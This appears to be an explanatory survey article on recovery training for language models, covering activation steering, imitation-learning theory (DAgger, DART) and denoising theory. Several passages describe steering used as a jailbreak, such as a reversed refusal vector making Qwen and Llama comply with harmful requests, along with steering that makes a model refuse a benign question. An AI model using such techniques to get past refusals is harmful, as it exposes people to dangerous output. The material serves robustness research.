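# Training language models to recover coherent behaviour from perturbed internal states

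## What it means to perturb a model's internal state and to recover

Recovery training refers to methods that start a language model from a disturbed state and train it to behave as it would have if undisturbed. The disturbance may be bad text that the model has to continue, or a direct change to the numbers the model computes while it processes text. People with access to those numbers can change them to combinations that never arose in ordinary training, and the model may then ramble, answer a different question, or comply with a request it would normally refuse. The hope is that a model trained to recover from such states will behave more normally the next time it is in one.

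### From text to activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, an embedding table first turns every token into a vector: a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, taking material from earlier tokens and adding it to the current token's vector. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this at each token:

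a = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

next h = a + MLP(a)

Both steps add to the existing vector without overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors that the model computes at every layer and every token are its activations, or internal state.

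The software then picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's earlier output therefore becomes part of its input, much like the user's words.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to the activations from outside:

h' = h + δ

To perturb the model's internal state, one picks a layer and one or more token positions, adds the vector δ to the residual stream there, and runs the remaining layers on the result, h'. The weights and the prompt do not change. The kinds of perturbation differ in how one obtains δ.

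The simplest perturbation is random noise, a vector with a random direction and a length that the experimenter sets. It serves mostly as a control, since it tends to have less effect than a meaningful vector of the same length. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on one task with Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. A random vector moved the model about a third as far towards the target answer as an equally long vector built for the task. But a vector built for a different task did at least as well as the one built for this task, whereas in Meta's Llama only the vector built for the task worked.

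Steering uses a chosen direction v at a strength α, so that δ = αv. The usual recipe for v contrasts prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran each of a set of multiple-choice questions twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and once in the letter that shows its opposite. They recorded the activation at the letter each time and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

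v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Suppose the residual stream had three entries instead of thousands, and we had two pairs of prompts. In the first pair, the positive prompt gives (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the negative prompt gives (0.0, 1.2, 0.5), so the difference is (2.0, −0.2, 0). In the second pair, the prompts give (1.6, 0.4, −0.3) and (0.0, 0.2, −0.3), so the difference is (1.6, 0.2, 0). The average difference is v = (1.8, 0, 0). The differences in the second entry were specific to each pair, and they cancel in the average. Steering a new state h = (0.5, 1.0, −1.0) at α = 2 gives h' = h + 2v = (4.1, 1.0, −1.0).

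A single pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult when unsteered, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

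Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a latent, and many latents correspond to a recognisable topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) boosted one latent at a time on every token the model generated. When they boosted a latent for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began an explanation of probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. This method is attractive because the latent's label describes the perturbation, though McKenzie and colleagues concede that the automatic labels are unreliable for many latents.

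One can also remove a direction from the state. For a unit vector u, adding δ = −(h·u)u to the state h removes its component along u. With u = (1, 0, 0), for example, the state (0.5, 1.0, −1.0) becomes (0, 1.0, −1.0). Similarly, with a sparse autoencoder, one can subtract a latent's current contribution to the state. Because δ depends on h, a state with no component along the removed direction does not change.

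Finally, an optimiser can search for the δ that does the most damage, within a limit on its length. The limit is necessary because a large enough δ breaks any model. Turner and colleagues distinguish vectors computed directly from activations, as theirs were, from vectors found by gradient search. Latent adversarial training trains a model against the most damaging perturbations that gradient search can find.

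### How far the disturbed states lie from ordinary ones

Effective pushes are often large. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation itself (in the toy example above, δ is 2.4 times as long as h). Shih and colleagues compared their steering vectors with the distance the activation moves when a change of prompt gets the model to do the task without steering. The vectors were 77 times that distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and the effect almost disappeared when they shrank the vectors to that distance. They chose one task per model because steering worked well there, so these ratios don't show what is typical.

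There is also a proof, in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), that steered states are new to the model. Prompts are strings of tokens and therefore countable, so the states they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Under mild assumptions about the network, a steered state has probability zero of matching one of those points. Even if a steering vector is designed to match one, the match fails at the next token.

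This result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only exact coincidence. A random push a millionth of the usual size would satisfy it just as well. For studying recovery, it is more useful to call an internal state off-distribution to the degree that it is unlike those the model reached during ordinary training. Strange text can also produce such states, even though any state produced by text is by definition reachable from a prompt.

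The strength of a perturbation affects how the model behaves. McKenzie and colleagues report that weak boosts had hardly any effect and strong ones produced nonsense or repetition, while the interesting cases occurred at intermediate strengths. Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because larger ones spoiled the text. The common explanation is that later layers decode a state less reliably the further it lies from natural ones. This is plausible, but *Why Steering Works* (2026) explicitly assumes it rather than measuring it.

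### How a disturbance lasts

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a perturbation at one layer and one token can spread both up through the later layers at the same token and forward into the tokens that follow.

The first route comes from the additive design. A vector added at layer 13 is still part of the sum at layer 14, and Elhage and colleagues point out that it stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. Shih and colleagues tested how long the effect depends on the added vector by adding it at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. Early subtraction eliminated the effect on the task, so the first few layers after the addition had not yet produced changes that could sustain the effect without the vector.

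A perturbation can affect later tokens through the text and through the key-value cache. If the perturbed state produces an off-topic word, that word joins the input, and even an unperturbed model would then have to continue from it. The cache stores two sets of vectors for each earlier token, keys and values, which attention uses when processing later tokens, so the software doesn't have to recompute the whole text for each new one. Both are computed directly from the residual stream, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that the cache holds no information beyond it. Perturbing the residual stream therefore also changes the cache.

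In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the cache. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept only while it computed the cache for a first exchange, whose text was fixed. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model might have access to such information, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The text was identical in both cases, so the cached activations must have caused the difference. Without the explanation, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%, so a trace of the injection can evidently remain in the cache while barely affecting what the model writes.

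McKenzie and colleagues instead isolated the effect of the text. They took off-topic text that a steered model had written and used it as a prefill for an unsteered copy, which had to continue the text as if it were the start of its own answer.

These channels explain why a single push can affect a model's behaviour long after the push has ended. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and pushed only the first token of its answer towards refusal. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens, which had not been pushed, also fell in the region typical of refusals. Shih and colleagues used a puzzle in which a model wrote down a running state after each move. They changed the internal representation of one written state but left the visible token alone. In the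 cleaner of two versions of the puzzle, each of the model's next three states followed the altered value in about 86% of cases.

A push at every token is another matter. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, slightly adapted, the state at token i is

h'ᵢ = F(h' at all earlier tokens, token i) + αv

where F stands for the model's ordinary computation. Each state starts from states that already contain the push, and then receives the push again. Belitsky and colleagues argue that small changes can compound in this way into "oversteering", which is why they prefer to edit the cache once. For a model that is to recover, the difference is considerable. After a one-off push the cause is gone and only its consequences remain to undo. Under a sustained push the cause acts afresh on every token, including the tokens in which the model is trying to correct itself.

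### Detection, resistance and recovery

The literature uses similar names for three ways a model might respond to a perturbation. Detection means the model reports the perturbation. Resistance means its behaviour changes little while the perturbation is still active. Recovery means its behaviour is disturbed at first and then returns to what it would have been without the perturbation.

A model can detect a perturbation without being able to resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected concepts, and the best caught 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not met in training. Yet in all five models they tested with factual questions, this training made it easier for a steering vector to produce the wrong answer. A model can also recover without detecting the perturbation, since an answer may return to its topic without comment.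 These silent returns are harder to count. When McKenzie and colleagues measured spontaneous self-correction under steering, they included only explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right", because the automatic judge they tried for silent returns badly overrated them.

A second distinction is between coherence and values. Coherence means fluent output that stays on the task, while values mean what the model will and will not do. A Llama model that declines to explain the colour of the sky is still fluent, but its line between acceptable and unacceptable requests has shifted. Conversely, producing word salad does not by itself mean that a model has become willing to help a poisoner.

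Fonseca Rivera and Africa give the best example of why the two should be measured separately, since their detection-trained models would seem to have improved if only fluency were measured. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. Detection-trained models stayed fluent at that strength, but their fluent answers were disproportionately the wrong ones favoured by the steering vector. The same kind of training also raised this Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering.

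### The training objective

In its general form, recovery training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the expected value of

−log p(y | x, h + δ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the undisturbed answer, and p is the probability that the perturbed model gives to that answer. The quantity −log p is smaller when y is more likely. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The expectation is an average over prompts and perturbations. When δ = 0, the objective reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

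The effect of training depends heavily on how δ and y are chosen, which the formula leaves open. Averaging over random noise prepares a model for typical perturbations, while latent adversarial training instead uses the worst δ within the limit. If y is the model's own answer without the perturbation, training can at best restore the model's unperturbed behaviour, including its flaws.

The starting point of the training target also matters. A loss computed from the first token of the answer rewards the model for never deviating, which is resistance. To train recovery, the example has to contain a disturbed stretch first, and the loss should count only the text after it. McKenzie and colleagues built examples with an off-topic opening, an admission of the mistake and then a correct answer. They left the opening out of the loss so that the model would not learn to go off topic. They did not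 steer the model during training.

The model can be trained with full fine-tuning, which changes all of its weights, or with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights W and trains only a small add-on ΔW, so the model runs on W + ΔW.

The training objective doesn't guarantee that a model that learns to withstand one family of perturbations will withstand another, or that learning to stay on topic will help it maintain its refusals. The question is whether training from disturbed states makes a model's coherence more robust, and whether it also makes its values more robust.

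## What imitation learning says about errors that build up

Robotics researchers dealt with disturbed states long before anyone steered a language model. In imitation learning, they train a system to perform a task by copying an expert. They have worked out in some detail when a small error grows into a large one, and what a learner gains from seeing corrections.

### Why copying the expert can fail

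The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, to predict what an expert would do in each state. The training data are recorded pairs of states and the expert's actions, such as what a driver sees and how far the driver turns the wheel. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do if the policy drifts to the edge of the road. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early self-driving car with this problem, which steered towards the edge and could not recover.

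Larger models and datasets have not removed the weakness. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-control models on a simulated arm with skills such as pushing and stacking. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 97.8% of runs when the instruction stayed the same and in 35.5% when it changed midway. Among the runs where it changed, switches from placing an object to pushing one succeeded 85% of the time, while switches from one placing task to another never succeeded.

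Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic account of how bad this can get. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states along the expert's own path. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

extra cost ≤ εT²

The policy visits the same states as the expert until their actions first differ, and the chance that they differ within T steps is at most εT. After that, training doesn't constrain the policy, so it may incur the maximum loss on as many as T steps. Multiplying that chance by T gives εT².

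The worst case can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item, but at test time it receives its own previous prediction. With a 1% error rate in training, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100. Language models usually train in the same way, with correct preceding text as input.

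### What a way back is worth

If a policy errs with probability 1% at each step of a 100-step task and cannot recover, its chance of being off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. On average, it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course. If the policy can instead return with probability one half at each step after going off course, the average falls to about 2, even though its chance of erring while on course is still 1% per step.

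The bound εT² equals 100 here, which places no limit on errors in a 100-step task. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate of 0.1%. If the policy cannot recover, it spends 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples that number. If it can recover, the figures are 0.2 and 0.4.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

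A learner can only copy the expert's way back if the training data show it. The method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects those examples in a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included. In early rounds the expert may take some of the steps, because a poor policy wanders into states that later policies will never reach.
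3. For every state visited, the expert names the action that would have been right there. This does not alter the run, which is already over. It only supplies labels.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. The loop returns to step 2. At the end, one keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of these policies satisfies

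extra cost ≤ uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and doesn't depend on T, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. When even the expert can't repair the mistake, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning.

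In the 100-step example, suppose that even the expert gets back with probability one half per step. A mistake then leads to two steps off the road on average, so u = 2 and uTε = 2, which matches the figure above. This property, which the literature calls recoverability, depends on the task and the expert, but training determines whether the learner makes use of it. A cloned policy can spend 37 steps off a road that the expert would return to in two, because no recording showed the expert returning.

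The ε in this bound, unlike the ε for cloning, measures the error of the best single policy on the states that the learners visited, which may be harder to handle than the expert's. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, stresses that DAgger's improved bounds depend on the loss a learner can achieve at the visited states, and on a training procedure whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. The bounds don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

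### DART: mistakes added to the demonstrations

Laskey and colleagues object to DAgger because labelling a robot's mistakes is tedious for the expert, a half-trained robot may visit dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computation. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that constantly switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so corrections are hard to give.

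DART leaves the expert in control and adds random noise to the expert's commands. If the noise jerks the wheel to the left, the expert steers back, so the recording includes a correction. After a first batch of demonstrations, DART trains a policy, measures how the policy's commands differ from the expert's, and makes the noise strongest in the directions where the policy errs most. It then scales the noise to match a guess at the final policy's error, and the expert records more demonstrations with this noise added.

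In four simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger's performance. On the hardest, a humanoid with 17 controls, it needed about a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less reward than the expert. Noise of equal strength in every direction, not matched to the policy's actual errors, did badly.

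Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per method, the robot succeeded 49% of the time with cloning and 79% with DART when the noise was three times the measured error. With noise at six times the error, DART's success rate was 72%, perhaps because the stronger noise made it harder for people to demonstrate well.

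Later evidence is more mixed. Robots often carry out a block of planned actions before looking at the scene again, partly to limit the build-up of errors. If noisy demonstrations stopped the build-up, shorter blocks should be enough. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that noise raised success in some settings, but it found no clear sign that shorter blocks were then enough. The test was a poor one, however, because it used a scripted expert and because noise introduces ambiguity.

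Laskey and colleagues also pointed out that DART gains nothing over cloning when the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. A later revision of the whole theory started from this case.

### When errors need not grow with length

Many researchers took the εT² bound to mean that cloning is unsuited to long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this reading is too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the log loss, −log p of the expert's action, which is also the standard loss for next-token prediction. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that with 95% probability

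shortfall ≤ 8R · log(40N) / n

where R is the highest total score a run can earn, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length T does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 14,000 demonstrations, the learner falls short by at most 1% of R, whether a run takes ten steps or ten thousand.

This is compatible with the older bound, which holds the error rate ε fixed while T grows. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as T rises. In their proof, they consider whether the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a whole run. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The errors don't compound because most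 runs contain no errors.

The result holds under three conditions. The set of policies the learner can choose from must include the expert's exact policy, which theorists call realisability. The total score must not grow with T, a condition met when a long mathematical answer receives one mark at the end. If every step earns its own score, R grows with T, and the shortfall can grow linearly with T, but not quadratically. N must not grow with T either, which is plausible when one set of weights handles every step, as in a transformer, but not when each step has its own policy. If the expert acts partly at random, the bound can still be independent of length, but the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

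Foster and colleagues checked this on a simulated walker and an Atari game with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and the shortfall did not grow with length. It did grow in their language task, the test closest to a language model, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert becoming more complex as the strings get longer, and the growing size of the expert's weights fits that explanation.

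The theorem covers runs that start normally and that the learner itself controls, and its guarantee relies on first errors being rare. Adding a vector to the activations directly causes the first error, and the theorem does not limit what happens next. The revision therefore weakens the case for recovery training as a way to correct a model's own small errors, but does not affect the case for using it against outside perturbations.

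### Learners that cannot match the expert

Realisability is a strong assumption even for a model's own slips, because no network of limited size reproduces the exact distribution of text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies misspecification, where the learner's set of models does not include the true one. It measures a model's error as the distance between its distribution over whole texts and the true distribution. In some of the paper's constructed cases, the best available model has an error of d, but next-token training with the log loss selects a model whose error is about T times d.

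They also proved that, in the worst case, no change to the loss removes this factor of T if the loss still scores one token at a time. The proof extends to some interactive methods, including a forerunner of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step. The training data contain enough information to avoid the growth, but the known method compares probabilities of entire sequences and is impractical to compute. The worst-case proof uses examples in which d is exponentially small, so it shows that errors can build up in this way, but not how much they do in real language models. A later section covers measurements of this.

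A limited learner may also gain more from corrections. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's opening move is so complicated that copying it takes an enormous number of demonstrations, while the move that repairs a bad opening is simple. Cloning has to learn the opening, but DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair, which takes only a handful of runs. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) broaden this idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* An interactive learner only has to be able to represent how well the expert would do from each state, which is often simpler than representing what the expert would do. Their method gained most when the learner's network was much less expressive than the expert's.

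The best theoretical argument for recovery training is probably that a model too limited to avoid every mistake may still be able to learn to repair one.

### Translating the theory to language models

Rohatgi and colleagues set out the usual way to treat text generation as imitation learning. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends it. Next-token training is then behaviour cloning, with the writers of the training text as the expert. DAgger can also be applied to language models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a student model works through a task and a teacher model supplies the action it would have taken at the states the student reached. Training on recovery from bad text is closely related to DAgger, as is DART. An off-topic opening planted in a training example, followed by its correction,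 serves the same purpose as the disturbance DART adds to an expert's demonstration.

The text fully describes an unperturbed model's state, because it determines the activations. The cache experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that this is no longer true after a perturbation, so the state must then include the cached vectors, which are continuous. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), cloning errors grow at most polynomially with length when actions are discrete tokens, but can grow exponentially when actions are continuous. In an unstable system, where small deviations grow by themselves, no method that learns only from the expert's own runs can prevent exponential growth in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that such systems require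 data from off the expert's path, and its method collects that data using noise, much as DART does.

These theorems concern errors in a robot's control signals, so they apply to activations only by analogy. A language model is arguably a mixture of the two cases. Choosing one token from a finite vocabulary throws away small differences between activations, while the cache carries them forward. Whether the model's layers amplify or damp a small perturbation is an empirical question.

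The analogy is weakest when it comes to who supplies the expert's label. A person or a stronger model can read a bad stretch of text and write a good continuation, but nobody can read the vector h + δ in this way, and no expert has ever had to act from it. The usual substitute for the expert is the same model without the perturbation. Using its answer as the target assumes that the right response to δ is to ignore it.

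Such labels are easy to produce, but how one collects them matters a lot. One can let the perturbed model write and have the unperturbed copy supply the next token at each step, which is close to DAgger. Alternatively, one can train the perturbed model to reproduce a complete answer that the copy wrote. This disturbs the activations but not the text, so the model gets no practice with the text it would itself produce under the perturbation, a mismatch like the one in behaviour cloning.

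The copy is not a perfect expert either, especially when it has to continue strange text. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied experts who slip at random. If an expert has a 5% chance of slipping at each step, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no slip. They proved that learning from recordings alone can then require an amount of data that grows exponentially with T, while asking the same imperfect expert about states the learner visits keeps the growth polynomial. But their analysis assumes the same rate of slips in every state, and a copy that does well on ordinary text may do much worse on text from a badly perturbed model.

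Recoverability also differs between coherence and values. A model that has wandered off topic can admit it and answer the question. The reader loses only a few sentences, so u is small. If the model has already written working instructions for a poison, no later refusal can take them back, and u is as large as the harm itself. The theory therefore favours recovery for lapses in coherence and resistance for the gravest lapses in values. It also does not guarantee any transfer between the two, because ε measures agreement with the expert only on the states visited in training. Training a model to correct harmless digressions does not show how it will behave halfway through a dangerous answer.

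### Pushes that continue at every step

All these bounds assume that the expert who takes over after a mistake can work undisturbed. Adding a vector at a single token fits this assumption reasonably well, but steering at every token does not. Suppose that, in the 100-step example, steering at every token raises the model's chance of going off course at each step from 1% to one half, while its chance of returning stays at one half. The model then spends 50 steps off course instead of 2, although its ability to recover has not changed.

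If we treat the push as part of the model so that the bounds still apply, the error rate measured in training is no longer that of the policy that runs. If the push is strong, this policy's error rate ε may be close to 1, and for any u of 1 or more, uTε is then close to or above the worst possible cost.

The other option is to treat the push as part of the environment, like a steady crosswind. DAgger's guarantee can then apply if the push was also active during training, but both quantities in the bound may be much larger. u has to reflect an expert who faces the same push, and ε may stay high if no setting of the weights produces the right answer under that push. The guarantee also covers only the pushes used in training.

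## What denoising theory predicts about training with noise

Denoising theory describes the correction a network learns when the disturbance is a change to a vector, whereas imitation learning theory only bounds how long a learner stays off course. Denoising theory gives an exact formula for the best response to random noise, and the formula also indicates which perturbations training with noise should fail to fix.

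### Learning to undo corruption

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. With enough internal capacity it can do this by copying, which teaches it nothing about the data. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) ruled out copying by setting a random share of each input's entries to zero and training the network to output the original from the damaged version. If the share is a quarter and the input is a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, the network has to fill in 196 pixels from the other 588. It can only do so by learning how the pixels of real digits depend on one another.

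Vincent and colleagues also applied this method to hidden layers, training each one to recover the output of the layer below from a corrupted version. Training on corrupted activations therefore predates the transformer. In their geometric explanation, natural inputs lie near a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Corruption usually moves an input off the surface, and the network learns to move it back, with bigger steps from further away. In a language model, the surface would consist of the states that ordinary text produces.

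### Which way the correction points

The mathematics is cleanest for Gaussian noise. Let x be a clean vector, x̃ the same vector after adding noise of variance σ² to each entry, and r(x̃) the network's output. If training minimises the squared error, the best possible output is the average of all the clean vectors that could have produced x̃, weighted by how probable each one is. This average satisfies

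r(x̃) − x̃ = σ² ∇log p(x̃)

Here p is the probability density of the noisy vectors. The gradient ∇log p, called the score, points in the direction in which p rises fastest. The learned correction therefore points towards more likely states.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents this as Tweedie's formula. The density p(x̃) is the integral, over all clean vectors x, of the probability of x times the probability that noise turns x into x̃. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to x̃ multiplies the integrand by (x − x̃)/σ². Dividing by p(x̃) then turns the integral into an average, so ∇log p(x̃) equals the average clean vector given x̃, minus x̃, all divided by σ².

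In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) proved that for small noise, the same relation holds approximately for the density of the clean data. They assumed only that the network is flexible enough and trains well. The network learns an estimate of the slope of the density at every point from samples alone.

A one-dimensional case shows how much a restorer can do. Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. The noisy values then have variance 1.25, and for a Gaussian the score is −x̃/1.25. The correction is 0.25 × (−x̃/1.25) = −0.2x̃, so the best restorer returns 0.8x̃. A noisy value of 2 becomes 1.6. The mean squared error falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, because the restorer can't tell how much of the 2 is noise and how much is real variation. (With the density of the clean data, the small-noise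 version gives 0.75x̃, which is close but no longer exact.)

For Gaussian data with natural variance s² along some direction and noise variance σ², the best denoiser keeps a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the noisy value. With σ² = 0.25, it removes 96% of any displacement when s² is 0.01 but only 1% when s² is 25. A denoiser therefore undoes displacements well along directions where natural states vary little and poorly where they vary a lot. It would probably undo little of the displacement caused by steering, since the usual steering vector is an average difference between natural states and so probably lies along directions in which they vary.

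Alain and Bengio also trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral. Its corrections pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral, shrank almost to zero on the arm itself, and reversed direction halfway between two arms. They chose the two best-looking results from several runs, and also show a network that failed to learn the right corrections far from the spiral. When the training noise is too small, the network gets no training in those regions and can behave strangely there. When the noise is too large, the network learns a blurred version of the data.

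### Noise as a penalty on curvature

Recovery training has a different target from a denoising autoencoder. The perturbed model has to give the right answer, and it doesn't matter whether any layer restores the clean state h along the way. To see what small noise does in this case, write L(h) for the loss on the right answer as a function of the hidden state. A small push δ changes it to

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

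where g is the slope of the loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose the entries of δ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The slope term averages to zero, because pushes in opposite directions cancel. In the last term, products of different entries also average to zero, while each squared entry averages to σ². That leaves σ² times the sum of the diagonal of H, its trace:

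average loss ≈ L(h) + (σ²/2) Tr(H)

The trace is the total curvature over all directions. Training with small noise therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on curvature.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked this out for noise added to a network's input. With one input, one output y and a target t, the second derivative of the squared error ½(y − t)² is

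y′² + (y − t)y″

The second part can be negative, so it cannot serve as a penalty on its own. But at the optimum the network outputs the average target, so the errors y − t cancel and, to this order of approximation, the second part disappears. The remaining part penalises y′², the squared sensitivity of the output to the input. Penalties of this kind favour smooth functions and are a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

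Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the result to noise in the hidden layers. Their penalty for each layer is

(σ²/2) Tr(JᵀH_out J)

where J measures how strongly the output scores respond to the hidden state, and H_out is the curvature of the loss in those scores. When they trained small image classifiers with this penalty in place of noise, the test loss followed nearly the same course.

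For the log loss, H_out depends on the model's confidence. With two possible answers, it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model gives both answers equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99%. The same sensitivity therefore produces a penalty about 25 times as large in the first case as in the second. This means a model can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident without becoming less sensitive.

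In either case, the training rewards the network for resisting noise rather than recovering from it, and the derivation applies only to small noise. Vincent and colleagues stressed that their own corruption was large and destroyed information, so their network had to fill in what was missing, whereas small additive noise only makes the learned function smoother.

### Curvature in language models

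The penalty sums curvature over all directions, so its effect depends on how evenly the curvature is spread. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this spread in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, covering 36 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Their loss was −log p of a first token that signals the behaviour, such as "I" for the start of a refusal, and they took its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector. The largest curvature was at least 50 times the smallest in every combination, and 3,727 times in one layer of Llama. They estimated only 40 of several thousand curvatures, so the true ratios are probably larger.

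An ordinary steering vector had only 1 to 5% of its squared length in the 15 sharpest directions, compared with about 0.4% expected for a random vector. When Azizi and colleagues removed this component, the gap between Llama's steered and unsteered next-token probabilities shrank by a factor of three to four. They attribute essentially all of the gap to the component, but that claim is too strong because a quarter to a third of the gap remained. They also found that steering with the sharp component alone produced the opposite of the intended behaviour on more than half of inputs in all 36 cases, but random vectors did so on 60 to 86% of inputs in most cases.

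Their jailbreaking test is more informative for recovery training. They reversed a refusal vector to make models comply with harmful requests. The sharp component alone worked poorly. Qwen complied fully with 2% of requests and gave incoherent partial answers to 40%, while Llama refused every request. Removing the sharp component from the full vector improved the jailbreak, raising the share of answers that were not refusals from 68% to 80% in Qwen and from 33% to 40% in Llama.

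Sharp directions therefore seem to damage coherence more than they change values. If training with noise flattened them, a steered model might stay fluent and stop refusing requests at least as easily as before. This is an inference, since Azizi and colleagues edited the steering vector and did not change the model. But a model insensitive to the vector's sharp component would respond much as if someone had removed that component.

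### Why random noise barely touches a concept

In a space of many dimensions, a random vector usually has a tiny component along any direction chosen in advance. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 entries and the noise vector has length 6. Its typical component along a given concept direction is 6/√4096, or about 0.09. A steering vector of the same length has a component of 6 along its own direction, 64 times as much. Only about one random draw in ten million would have a component as large as 0.5 along the concept direction. For a typical component of 6, the noise would need a length of 384, which would presumably destroy the rest of the state.

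The curvature penalty includes the concept direction, but only as one of 4,096 terms. Suppose one direction has curvature 1,000 and all the others have curvature 1. For a push of fixed length, the curvature term in the loss is then about 800 times as large along the sharp direction as it is on average over random directions. Noise training reduces the sharp curvature, but the noise moves the state only about 0.09 along that direction, and a loss that is flat over that distance can still be steep at a distance of 6.

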